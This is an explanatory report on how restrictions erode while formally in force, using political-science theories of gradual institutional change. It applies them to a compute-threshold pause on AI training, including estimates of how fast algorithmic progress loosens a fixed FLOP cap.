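# How technology restrictions weaken without being repealed, and what this means for an AI pause set by a compute limit

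## Restrictions on paper and restrictions in effect

A technology restriction is a rule that forbids, caps or sets conditions on the development, sale or use of a technology. Examples include export controls on advanced chips and a ban on a class of pesticide. Anyone can look up a restriction's text, but its effect is harder to see. A restriction's effective stringency is how much of the targeted activity it actually stops at a given time, whatever its wording.

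Erosion is a fall in a restriction's effective stringency while the restriction formally stays in force. Suppose a town bans lorries heavier than ten tonnes from its centre. Hauliers switch to nine-tonne lorries that carry as much as the old twelve-tonne ones did, the council lets the brewery's lorries through, and nobody staffs the weighbridge after the first winter. A few years later, the centre has nearly as much freight traffic as before, although the signs are still up and no councillor has ever voted to lift the ban.

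Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt any artificial intelligence (AI) training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Erosion could weaken such a halt even if it stayed in law for years.

### Repeal, postponement and erosion

Erosion is easiest to recognise when compared with open repeal. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 required companies working on the most powerful general models to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the finished models, how they were protected, and how they performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). The order required these reports but did not prohibit any training. The reporting rule initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than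 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace these thresholds with a fuller definition and update it regularly.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked it. His Order 14148, which stands in full in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), is a list of 78 earlier orders and memoranda, and Order 14110 is the 59th entry. Nobody has to estimate what became of the 10^26 reporting line. Its end has a date and a signature, and people who disliked the change knew what to object to and whom to blame. (Political scientists call the removal of an old rule in favour of a new one displacement, and set it apart from drift, conversion and layering, in which the old rule stays.)

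When the same administration returned to the most advanced models in June 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it chose a different kind of trigger. According to the Congressional Research Service, a classified benchmarking process determines whether a system qualifies as a "covered frontier model". Outsiders who know roughly how much computation a model took can compare that amount with a published limit, but they cannot check a model against a classified test, so a later loosening of the test would be hard for them to see.

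Postponement is a borderline case. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring and credit assessment. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The legislators explained in the recitals that they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule.

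Strictly, the delay is not erosion, because Parliament and Council changed the text openly, through the ordinary legislative procedure. Yet the AI Act as a whole stayed in force, while a company that released a hiring tool in September 2026 faced none of the Act's high-risk duties. The delay will also have effects after the new date, because a system that reaches the market before then stays exempt for as long as its design does not change significantly. Once one unit has been sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The delay therefore extends this exemption to another sixteen months of stand-alone products, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The same regulation narrows the term "safety component", on which part of the high-risk classification rests.

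The law also tightened the rules by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council featured that ban prominently in its announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, carried under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. A commentary in the National Law Review warned businesses against treating the law as a broad pause on AI regulation. The law is probably best described as an open repeal with an end date, plus an exemption that will continue after the repeal ends.

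### How much of a restriction is left

Erosion leaves no signature, so anyone who claims to have found it has to show that the effect has shrunk. A simple decomposition helps to say where to look. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose, with invented numbers, and comes from no published model:

effective stringency = c × (1 − w) × p

Here c is the share of the targeted activity that the rule's definition covers, w is the share of covered activity that exemptions or waivers release, and p is the share of the remaining covered activity in which people obey the rule. An exemption excludes a class of conduct in advance, while a waiver is permission for a named party or case.

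Each factor applied to Order 14110. The computation figures fixed c. Under a neighbouring part of the same section, foreign resellers for American cloud companies were to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a company from this rule for a particular reseller or type of account, which would have raised w. The value of p depended on whether companies reported fully and whether anybody in government checked.

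A restriction might start well, with a definition that covers 95% of the activity. Officials exempt 2% of what it covers, and people comply in 95% of the remaining cases. Some years later, the definition covers 70% of the activity, officials exempt 20% of that, and people comply in 70% of the remaining cases.

| Factor | At the start | Later | Stringency if only this factor had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
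| c (covered) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1 − w (not released) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| p (obeyed) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Product | 0.88 | 0.39 | |

The rule used to stop 88% of what it was aimed at and now stops 39%, though none of its text has been repealed. No single factor lost much more than a quarter of its value. Someone who tracked only compliance would have estimated that the rule still stopped about 65%, and would have missed the further drop caused by the other two factors. If the government hired enough inspectors to bring compliance back to 0.95 and did nothing else, the rule would still stop only 53%.

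The formula can mislead in practice because its factors may not be independent. If ten of every hundred covered developers intend to go ahead whatever the rule, then p is 0.90 when there are no waivers. If officials then give waivers to those ten, w rises to 0.10 and p rises to 1.00, so the product is still 0.90. Combining the waiver rate from the second period with the compliance rate from the first would give 0.81, which is wrong for both periods. Waivers can also lower p, because the remaining developers may see less reason to obey once a few competitors are exempt.

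The shares also need a unit, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose twenty companies train large models, and one that does 40% of all the training computation gets a waiver. Then w is 0.05 if we count companies and 0.40 if we count computation. For a restriction meant to prevent one disastrous product, stopping even 99% of the targeted activity could be too little, because the remaining 1% may include the product people feared. A rule's text also doesn't always settle what the targeted activity is, and two people who disagree about the rule's purpose will compute different values of c from the same facts.

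### Why regulators count computation

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which a rule applies.

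FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures a machine's speed in operations per second. Order 14110 used both measures, since it also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough internal connections and could reach 10^20 operations per second. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run slower, so a training run would take longer.

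Regulators use computation as a proxy for what a model will be able to do, which they cannot measure well. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, which explains this choice, calls cumulative training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the case at more length. Computation is a quantity, so it leaves less room for argument than a judgement of danger. Training a leading model also takes a great deal of it, and the paper cites an estimate that the amount used for top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Finally, regulators can act on computation before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model look only for the dangers that the testers have thought of.

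Compute thresholds use training computation as a stand-in for capability, and the two can stop tracking each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better methods will keep lowering the computation a capable model needs, so any fixed number will go out of date. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They want lawmakers to provide for changing the number and, if necessary, what it measures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and argues that training computation no longer determines capability at the frontier, because developers can get more out of a model by using more computation for inference. He found no obligations tied to inference in the EU threshold, the American threshold or the British code of practice. None of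 these writers wants to abandon compute thresholds, but they disagree about how far regulators can rely on a threshold alone.

### The thresholds in law, and a pause

By late 2026, Western law had only a few main compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This provision has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The Commission may amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and must do so when necessary. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026 but left the figure unchanged.

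California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

These thresholds all trigger duties rather than a halt. A company that crosses 10^26 in California takes on paperwork, publicity and some legal exposure, but goes on training. A compute-threshold pause would instead prohibit training AI models with more computation than the stated amount. Even if the number were the same, a developer just above it would lose the model rather than some staff time, and so would have much more reason to contest how officials count computation, ask for an exception or find a way to stay just below the limit.

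As of late 2026, no government appears to have imposed a binding pause of this kind. Claims about how one would hold up are therefore inferences from theory, restrictions on other technologies, the thresholds just described, and the pauses AI companies have imposed on themselves.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button that would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and controls on their production and export. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted an agreement for the United States and China to sign first. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the ban on training begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European reporting line. The *Summary* estimates that about 30 models had already passed that line by 2025. MIRI is thus asking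 governments to ban training at a scale that was already routine in the industry, whereas a limit above the largest existing models would only have stopped further growth.

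## Drift, conversion and layering: the theory of gradual institutional change

Political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for erosion while studying pensions and health insurance. In the 1990s Paul Pierson asked why conservatives in Britain and the United States had achieved so few of the welfare cuts they wanted. He argued that cutting a programme imposes large losses on people who notice them, while each taxpayer gains only a little. The programmes were also popular, and organised groups had formed around them and were ready to defend them. Pierson concluded that the basic structure of social policy had held, and most later research agreed.

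Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that the big American programmes had survived, but argued that they protected people less than before. The programmes' designers had assumed a household with one male earner in steady work, but since then jobs had become less secure, divorce more common and medical care more expensive. He and the economist Nigar Nargis estimated that the variation in families' incomes over time more than doubled between 1974 and 1998.

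Some of his clearest numbers come from health insurance. Most Americans had private insurance, usually through an employer, and the government subsidised it through tax relief. The relief stayed in place, but between 1979 and 1998 the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%, and among the lowest-paid fifth from almost 42% to just over 26%.

Part of the explanation is a clause in ERISA, a 1974 law on workplace benefits, that hardly anyone noticed when Congress passed it. The clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Until then, most plans had belonged to insurers that pooled workers from many firms. The exemption gave large employers a reason to leave those pools and pay only their own workers' claims, and their departure made insurance harder to get for small firms and people with costly illnesses. After that, the large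 employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

In Hacker's account, what a policy's opponents do depends on how easily they can get what they want within the existing policy and how hard it would be to replace. Replacement is hard in the United States because a bill must pass two chambers, and a filibuster or presidential veto can stop it. Each of these is a veto point, where an actor can block a formal change of the rules. Opponents of a popular programme must get past all of them in public to abolish it, but they need only one to block an update. The failure of President Clinton's plan to extend health coverage in the early 1990s left tens of millions of people uninsured, but a count of enacted cuts would not include it.

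The evidence for the shrinkage is stronger than the evidence for its causes. Medical costs rose much faster than wages, so some employers would probably have dropped insurance under any government. Hacker accepts that drift can be entirely unintentional, calls part of his survey impressionistic, and reports that public coverage of poor families and children grew. The political part of his argument rests on episodes such as the ERISA clause and the Clinton plan, in which opponents organised to stop an update that others were pressing for.

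### Four modes of change

Hacker called the ERISA episode drift. For other changes that left the old policy in place, he used two terms from colleagues, conversion and layering. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen published an inventory of such patterns in 2005. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen built on the inventory and tried to explain why one pattern occurs rather than another. They define institutions as lasting rules and practices that structure behaviour, which includes long-lived regulations as well as constitutions.

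Displacement is the replacement of old rules by new ones. It can happen overnight in a revolution, or slowly, as when people in China moved from state-controlled arrangements into markets. Layering places new rules on top of or beside old ones. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private pensions, hoping these would grow over time. Drift is a change in the effects of rules because their surroundings have changed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by not reallocating parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities. Conversion is a change in how people apply rules whose text stays the same.

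Mahoney and Thelen separate the four modes with four yes-or-no questions:

| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does anyone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the impact or enactment of the old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

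The dashes mark questions that do not apply, because displaced rules no longer exist. Drift and conversion differ only in the neglect row. In drift, people who could adjust the rule leave it alone while circumstances change. In conversion, somebody exploits an ambiguity in the rule to put it to a different use.

The "no" for layering in the third row is odd, since Mahoney and Thelen also write that new rules change how the original ones structure behaviour. They may mean that officials continue to apply the old rule as before to cases the new one doesn't cover. For example, a ban with a new exemption is just as strict for everyone it still covers, but it may prevent far less than it used to.

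### The gap between a rule and its application

Older theories made such changes hard to see. Some sociologists treated institutions as scripts that people follow without thinking. Some rational-choice theorists treated them as equilibria, in which each person obeys because obeying is the best response to what everyone else does. In both views, people comply almost automatically, and change has to come from an outside shock.

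Mahoney and Thelen instead treat compliance as a variable. Rules distribute money and power, so the people who lose by them keep contesting what they mean and how strictly officials enforce them, and the people who gain must keep working to preserve them. No rule covers every situation, and its drafters cannot foresee all its later uses. A rule also depends on unwritten understandings, which can fade while the text stays the same, and the people who apply it are often not the people who wrote it. For these reasons, Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to start in the "gaps" or "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement.

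In one of their examples, a law grew stronger instead of eroding. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 set up the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with discrimination at work, but a political compromise left the agency weak, almost by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the statute became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A gap between a law's text and its practice can therefore tighten a restriction as well as loosen it, so finding such a gap is not enough to show erosion.

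### Which mode, and who pursues it

To predict the mode of change, Mahoney and Thelen ask two things. Do defenders of the current rules have strong or weak possibilities of vetoing change? And do the rules leave people little or much discretion in interpreting and enforcing them? Each combination has its typical mode and its typical kind of change agent, the name they give to whoever brings the change about:

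| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

When vetoes are strong and a rule leaves little discretion, challengers can neither remove the rule nor bend it, but they can often add something beside it. Subversives do this while obeying the rules and hiding how much they would like to replace them. Under authoritarian rule in Brazil, campaigners for locally run health care built up municipal services inside the centralised system. Brazil adopted a decentralised system after its return to democracy.

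Drift is more likely where vetoes are strong and there is much discretion in applying the rules. Defenders of a rule can veto its repeal, but they cannot use a veto to force the action needed to maintain it. Parasitic symbionts benefit from a rule while working against its purpose, so they want it to stay on the books. In Kenya, swindlers relied on people's trust in the official system of land titles to sell forged documents, and each forgery reduced that trust. Politicians did not suppress the trade, and began offering to protect property in return for political support.

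If vetoes are weak and discretion is small, a rule is easier to abolish than to bend. This gives insurrectionaries, who openly reject the rule and do not always obey it, their best chance. If vetoes are weak and discretion is large, people can use the rule for their own purposes without abolishing it. Opportunists do this, and have no fixed view on whether the rule should survive. In 1981, for example, a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions inside the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in those laws to set up rival forms of worker representation within the firm, which weakened the unions.

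### Sorting the routes of erosion

The table below uses these modes to classify the five routes by which a restriction can weaken. The classification is this report's own, as Mahoney and Thelen did not have technology restrictions in mind. The last column gives the factor that each route mainly lowers in the formula c × (1 − w) × p, where c is coverage, w is the share released and p is compliance.

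| Route | Nearest mode | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold stays fixed while technology improves | Drift | c |
| Officials redefine a term or a way of counting | Conversion | c |
| Lawmakers add exemptions | Layering | 1 − w |
| Officials grant waivers | Between conversion and layering | 1 − w |
| Enforcement lacks money, staff or powers | Drift or conversion, depending on the cause | p |

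An exemption written into the original rule does not count as layering, because nothing is added to the rule later. If businesses gradually reorganize so that more of their activity falls under the exemption, the process is drift, as it was when American employers moved into the space that ERISA had left open.

Waivers fit the theory less well, because an official who grants one is using a power that the law provides, not neglecting or reinterpreting the rule. If a legislature creates that power years after the ban, the change is layering. If the power was there from the start and officials begin to use it routinely when the drafters meant it for emergencies, the change looks more like conversion, because the wording is the same and the use is new. But the four modes describe changes in general rules, while a waiver concerns one applicant. A single waiver may have no measurable effect, so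 any erosion comes from the pattern of decisions. Hacker shows why waivers attract people who cannot get a law passed. In the late 1980s Republican administrations used them to loosen federal welfare rules because the left could block such changes in Congress but not in the waiver process.

Under-resourced enforcement is even harder to classify. Mahoney and Thelen treat it as drift, and their example is workplace safety in the United States, where results have varied greatly between presidencies depending on how vigorously inspectors enforced the rules. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, also count it as drift when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with population or with changes in the activity they inspect. That label fits when the industry grows and the inspectorate stays the same size. But a minister can halve the inspectorate, or direct its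 attention elsewhere, without any change in circumstances, and such a decision is closer to conversion. Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that the two modes often overlap and mention a drift-like type of conversion, in which an agency puts off the internal maintenance of a policy. To tell which has happened, one has to find out why the number of inspectors fell behind.

### Why precise numbers drift

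The upper right cell of Mahoney and Thelen's table links drift with much discretion, which is hard to square with compute thresholds. A limit of 10^25 FLOP leaves an official very little to interpret, yet a fixed number seems about as prone to drift as a rule can be. Their own example, the allocation of parliamentary seats in Japan, raises the same difficulty. Seats are allocated by exact numbers, and the ruling party needed no latitude in applying them because it only had to leave them unchanged.

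Hacker had earlier sorted the modes along two similar dimensions, and Mahoney and Thelen write that they adopted their table, with modifications, from a later version of his work. Compared with his 2004 article, the result is different in every cell:

| Barriers to formal change | Discretion | Hacker | Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Drift | Layering |
| Strong | Much | Conversion | Drift |
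| Weak | Little | Layering | Displacement |
| Weak | Much | Open revision | Conversion |

Some of the disagreement between the two tables comes from how they define the dimensions. Hacker means barriers to legislation. People who cannot get a bill through Congress turn to agencies, employers and state governments, where the same opponents cannot stop them, so strong barriers push them towards conversion. Mahoney and Thelen also include vetoes over how officials apply a rule, which make conversion difficult too. The tables therefore rest on different assumptions about whether the people who could block a repeal could also block a reinterpretation. For a restriction on AI, the answer would depend on the country, particularly on how readily its courts overrule a regulator.

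The rest of the disagreement arises because Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" for two processes. Circumstances may change without anyone updating the rule, or officials may become lax in enforcing it. Only the second process requires officials to have discretion.

Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, dropped the link between drift and discretion. In their account, drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Their example of drift is the American minimum wage, an exact dollar figure that loses value as prices rise. Their example of conversion is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress aimed at business trusts acting "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded federal courts that the phrase also covered trade unions. Litigants can reinterpret a loose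 phrase like this much more easily than an exact figure.

On the 2015 account, a precise compute threshold is fully exposed to drift but partly protected from conversion. The protection is only partial because someone still has to decide which operations count. Discretion matters again if an official can change the number. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 figure, so whether that figure drifts depends on how the Commission uses this power, much as in Mahoney and Thelen's cell. If only a legislature could amend it, opponents of an update could block the bill without help from a friendly official, and Hacker's cell would fit better.

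### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that labels such as drift describe what happened to a weakened rule without explaining why. Mahoney and Thelen made nearly the same complaint about the 2005 inventory, and they offered their table as the remedy because it ties each mode to conditions that a researcher can check in advance. The table is a weaker remedy if two careful versions of it give different answers in every cell. Executive Order 14110 fits the 2010 version, which predicts displacement when vetoes are weak and a rule leaves little to interpret. A president can revoke an executive order alone, the 10^26 reporting threshold left little to interpret, and the order was displaced. But this is only one case, and new presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders. The three conditions of 2015 are more useful for prediction, because each can be assessed before a proposed rule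 is adopted.

The theory is also weak on measurement. In 2004 Hacker conceded that good data were lacking even on benefit rules, let alone on how officials carried them out. Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston's 2014 article *From Metaphors to Measures* called for observable indicators of gradual change. Galvin and Hacker cite it, together with work by Daniel Béland and others, when they write that political scientists now have a toolkit for detecting drift. They are less confident about public debate, because showing that inaction did harm means arguing that an update would have produced a different outcome, and opponents can always contest that. A compute threshold might be an easier case, since analysts can estimate how much computation a model took, but they would still need to agree on what the threshold was meant to stop.

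The theory also has little to offer on why some rules hold. Neither Hacker's table nor Mahoney and Thelen's has a cell for "no change", so the tables alone suggest that every rule is changing. The accompanying texts do discuss what makes rules last. Hacker lists what makes a policy durable: large organisations that were expensive to set up, sizeable groups that benefit, and commitments around which people plan their lives. The American old-age pension has all of these. Cash assistance for poor families had a weak and scattered constituency, and Congress overhauled it in 1996. Mahoney and Thelen describe mutualistic symbionts, people who adopt a rule they did not write and strengthen it. German unions opposed firm-based vocational training in the late nineteenth century, but defended it once many of their members had trained that way. The 2015 conditions also imply that drift should not occur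 when a rule's surroundings hardly affect it, when its design brings regular updates, or when nobody can block those updates.

Defenders of a drifting policy receive too little attention. Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that research on drift had mostly followed the winners who block updates, so they studied the losers, tracing four American policies over long periods. Drift narrowed the reach of labour law and health policy and expanded welfare and disability insurance. In each case the original backers had to push back, adapt or fade, and new groups formed around the problems that drift had created. Because the old rule was still in force, both the backers and the new groups had to work around it, usually in places their opponents did not control. Major legislation eventually passed on health care and welfare, but not on labour law or disability insurance. Because Galvin and Hacker deliberately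 chose policies that had already drifted a long way, their cases cannot show how often defenders notice drift early and prevent it.

### From benefits to bans

Pierson's explanation of why welfare programmes survive depends on who loses when they are cut, and for many technology bans the pattern of losses is reversed. Pensioners know what they would lose if their pensions shrank. People whom a ban has spared an accident usually do not know it, while the companies that the ban holds back know very well what they are losing. Lifting a ban would then bring large gains to a few firms and spread the added risk thinly over everyone else. If so, opponents would have less need to weaken the ban quietly and could simply ask for repeal. Hacker's reason for stealth applies to a ban only where the public strongly supports it or where formal change has to pass many veto points. A pause imposed by a president's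 executive order might meet neither condition, while one based on a treaty or a statute would at least meet the second.

The source of the change also differs. Divorce rates and medical prices rose for reasons that had little to do with anyone's wish to weaken the welfare state. Under a compute limit, the restricted companies would produce some of the improvements that make the limit obsolete, and the limit would give them a reason to look for methods that need less computation. They resemble the employers who moved into the ERISA exemption more than the families whose incomes became less stable. The theory generally describes drift as policymakers failing to respond when circumstances change, which probably understates how hard regulated firms work to change those circumstances.

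The evidence for the theory extends beyond pensions and health insurance, however. It includes workplace safety rules, labour law, land titles and competition law, and in each case somebody wants to do what a rule forbids or makes costly. The Sherman Act is a prohibition in the strict sense. Conversion loosened this ban and also turned it against unions, which Congress had not set out to restrain. The welfare cases do not show this second danger. None of these rules halts the development of a technology, though. Most of the cases also run over decades, while a pause on AI training might have to hold for only a few years, or might fail within a few months.

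## Drift: a fixed compute limit while AI training improves

The federal minimum wage in the United States has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009 because Congress has not changed it. Adjusted for inflation with the Consumer Price Index, it was worth $6.54 in 2009 dollars by July 2015, $6.03 by July 2020 and $4.83 by July 2025. An employer paying the minimum in 2025 therefore paid a third less in real terms than one paying it in 2009.

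An old rule is a case of drift only if somebody could have updated it and others blocked the update or let it lapse. Galvin and Hacker list among the marks of drift that a realistic revision was available and that policymakers purposely did not adopt it. They also accept milder cases, in which legislators put other business first or can't assemble a majority. The minimum wage meets the test, because in 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it to $15 by 2025 and the Senate never voted on it. A bylaw on where to tether horses has almost no effect today, but it isn't a case of drift, because it has nothing left to do and so nobody has proposed an update that would restore it.

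Drift also changes later politics, because supporters of a drifting rule have to work around it elsewhere. Some thirty states now have higher minimum wages, but a worker in Texas is still guaranteed only the federal $7.25 an hour. Galvin and Hacker expect such workarounds to cause new problems and new quarrels among supporters. They also warn that people often notice drift late, when the groups that gain from it may already be strong enough to prevent a correction. A compute cap could become hard to correct in the same way, since companies would build products just under it and any proposal to lower it would threaten those products.

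### What a fixed cap allows after three years

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes K FLOP today will take K/g^t FLOP after t years. A developer under a fixed cap of C FLOP can therefore, after t years, reach capabilities that would have taken up to C × g^t FLOP at the start.

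The table applies this to a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The values of g span most of the published central estimates.

| g | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that would keep the original effect | Time for a fixed cap to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 10 | 10^28 | 10^22 | 12 months |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

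Even in the first row, developers who obeyed the cap could after three years train a model that would have taken more than 10^26 operations at the start, the level at which California's duties begin. In the comparison with wages, American prices took sixteen years after 2009 to rise by half, while at g = 3 the allowance under a fixed compute cap grows by half in less than five months.

Inspectors would find no violations while this happened, because training a model with a dangerous capability is legal once it can be done within the cap. Compliance can therefore be perfect while coverage (the c in the formula from the first section) falls towards zero.

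A lower initial cap gives a government more time, and each tenfold reduction adds the number of months in the last column. Suppose the capability people fear initially takes 10^27 FLOP to train and the cap is 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft agreement. Training methods must then become a thousand times more efficient before a developer can legally reach that capability. This takes a little over six years at g = 3, three years at g = 10, and about twenty months at g = 60.

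These figures assume that g is constant, the same for every capability, and unaffected by the cap. The last assumption is the most doubtful, but even if all three hold, the size of g is hard to determine.

### Estimates of g

The most familiar figure, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Since about 2024, developers have gained a great deal from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

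Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models from 2023 to 2025 and counted post-training gains. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he found the first model to reach the score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these models. The median line implies that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls 16× a year, and an average using his own subjective weights implies about 60×. The method is noisy, with individual lines ranging from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimates 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

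A critic in the discussion under the post suspected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median. The critic withdrew the claim but still argued that later models have had more training aimed at the tests and use more computation at inference, which the training count leaves out. The two disagreed mostly about how to interpret such numbers. Scher expected that in September 2026, matching the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take as little as a twentieth of its training computation, while his critic expected roughly a thirteenth.

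*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives three estimates, one for each method its researchers tried. Their main statistical model gives 6× a year, a different regression gives 20×, and a direct comparison of models, much like Scher's, gives about 10×.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviews these studies in an informal essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author, who also worked on the 3× study, now puts g at about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, after counting all training computation. He adds that his answer might be different on another day.

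| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6×, 10× or 20×, by method | 2× to 50× for the 6× figure |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, some post-training | 20× overall | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | All training, a personal best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

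Some of the spread arises because the studies cover different periods and stages of training. The rest comes from weak data. Developers often keep their training computation secret, so researchers rely on estimates, and a line through the record-holders favors models whose computation has been underestimated. Statistical models avoid that problem but need other assumptions. The 3× study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have biased the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

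*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three figures for progress, all 3× or 4× a year, but their agreement may well be a coincidence. One is the pre-training estimate, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the third concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher estimates catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, the improvement that better methods bring to the best models for a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because nobody trained a huge model with 2012 methods to serve as a comparison.

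Developers often catch up faster because they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capability and took about 3% of the teacher's training computation. According to the Epoch essay, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but doesn't produce models more capable than the strongest one available.

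Which rate matters depends on what governments want the pause to prevent. If they want to keep existing capabilities from spreading, the catch-up rate is the relevant one. If they fear a model stronger than any that exists, the catch-up rate overstates the danger, because no stronger model would be available as a teacher. The best models trained before the pause would still exist, so capabilities under the cap would probably rise quickly to the level of those models and more slowly after that. With a cap as low as 10^24, which developers had already exceeded many times, the quick phase could last a long time.

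*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts progress at 3× to 60× a year. The 60× figure is Scher's weighted average, which Scher doesn't adopt as his best guess. Both men's work comes from MIRI, which wants a halt, so readers might reasonably discount that figure. They can't dismiss it entirely, though, because the Epoch estimate of 10× came from someone who doesn't share MIRI's programme. The uncertainty would also make it hard for a regulator to keep the cap up to date. To preserve its effect for three years, the regulator would have to cut the cap 27-fold at the low end of Barnett's range and 216,000-fold at the high end.

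### What a training count leaves out

Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions, because someone might eventually be able to train a dangerous model below the threshold, and later on a cluster too small to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and Barnett thinks compute-based controls would then probably be unworkable.

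Inference can also add capability after training has ended. A model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, or make many attempts and choose among them. This extra work often improves the answer, but none of it is included in the training count. Ho and Berg, in an estimate listed by Epoch AI, found that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training computation. At g = 3, that equals 25 months of drift at once. The highest estimates of g already include some of this gain, because Scher scored reasoning models at their most thorough setting, so adding the two together would count that part twice.

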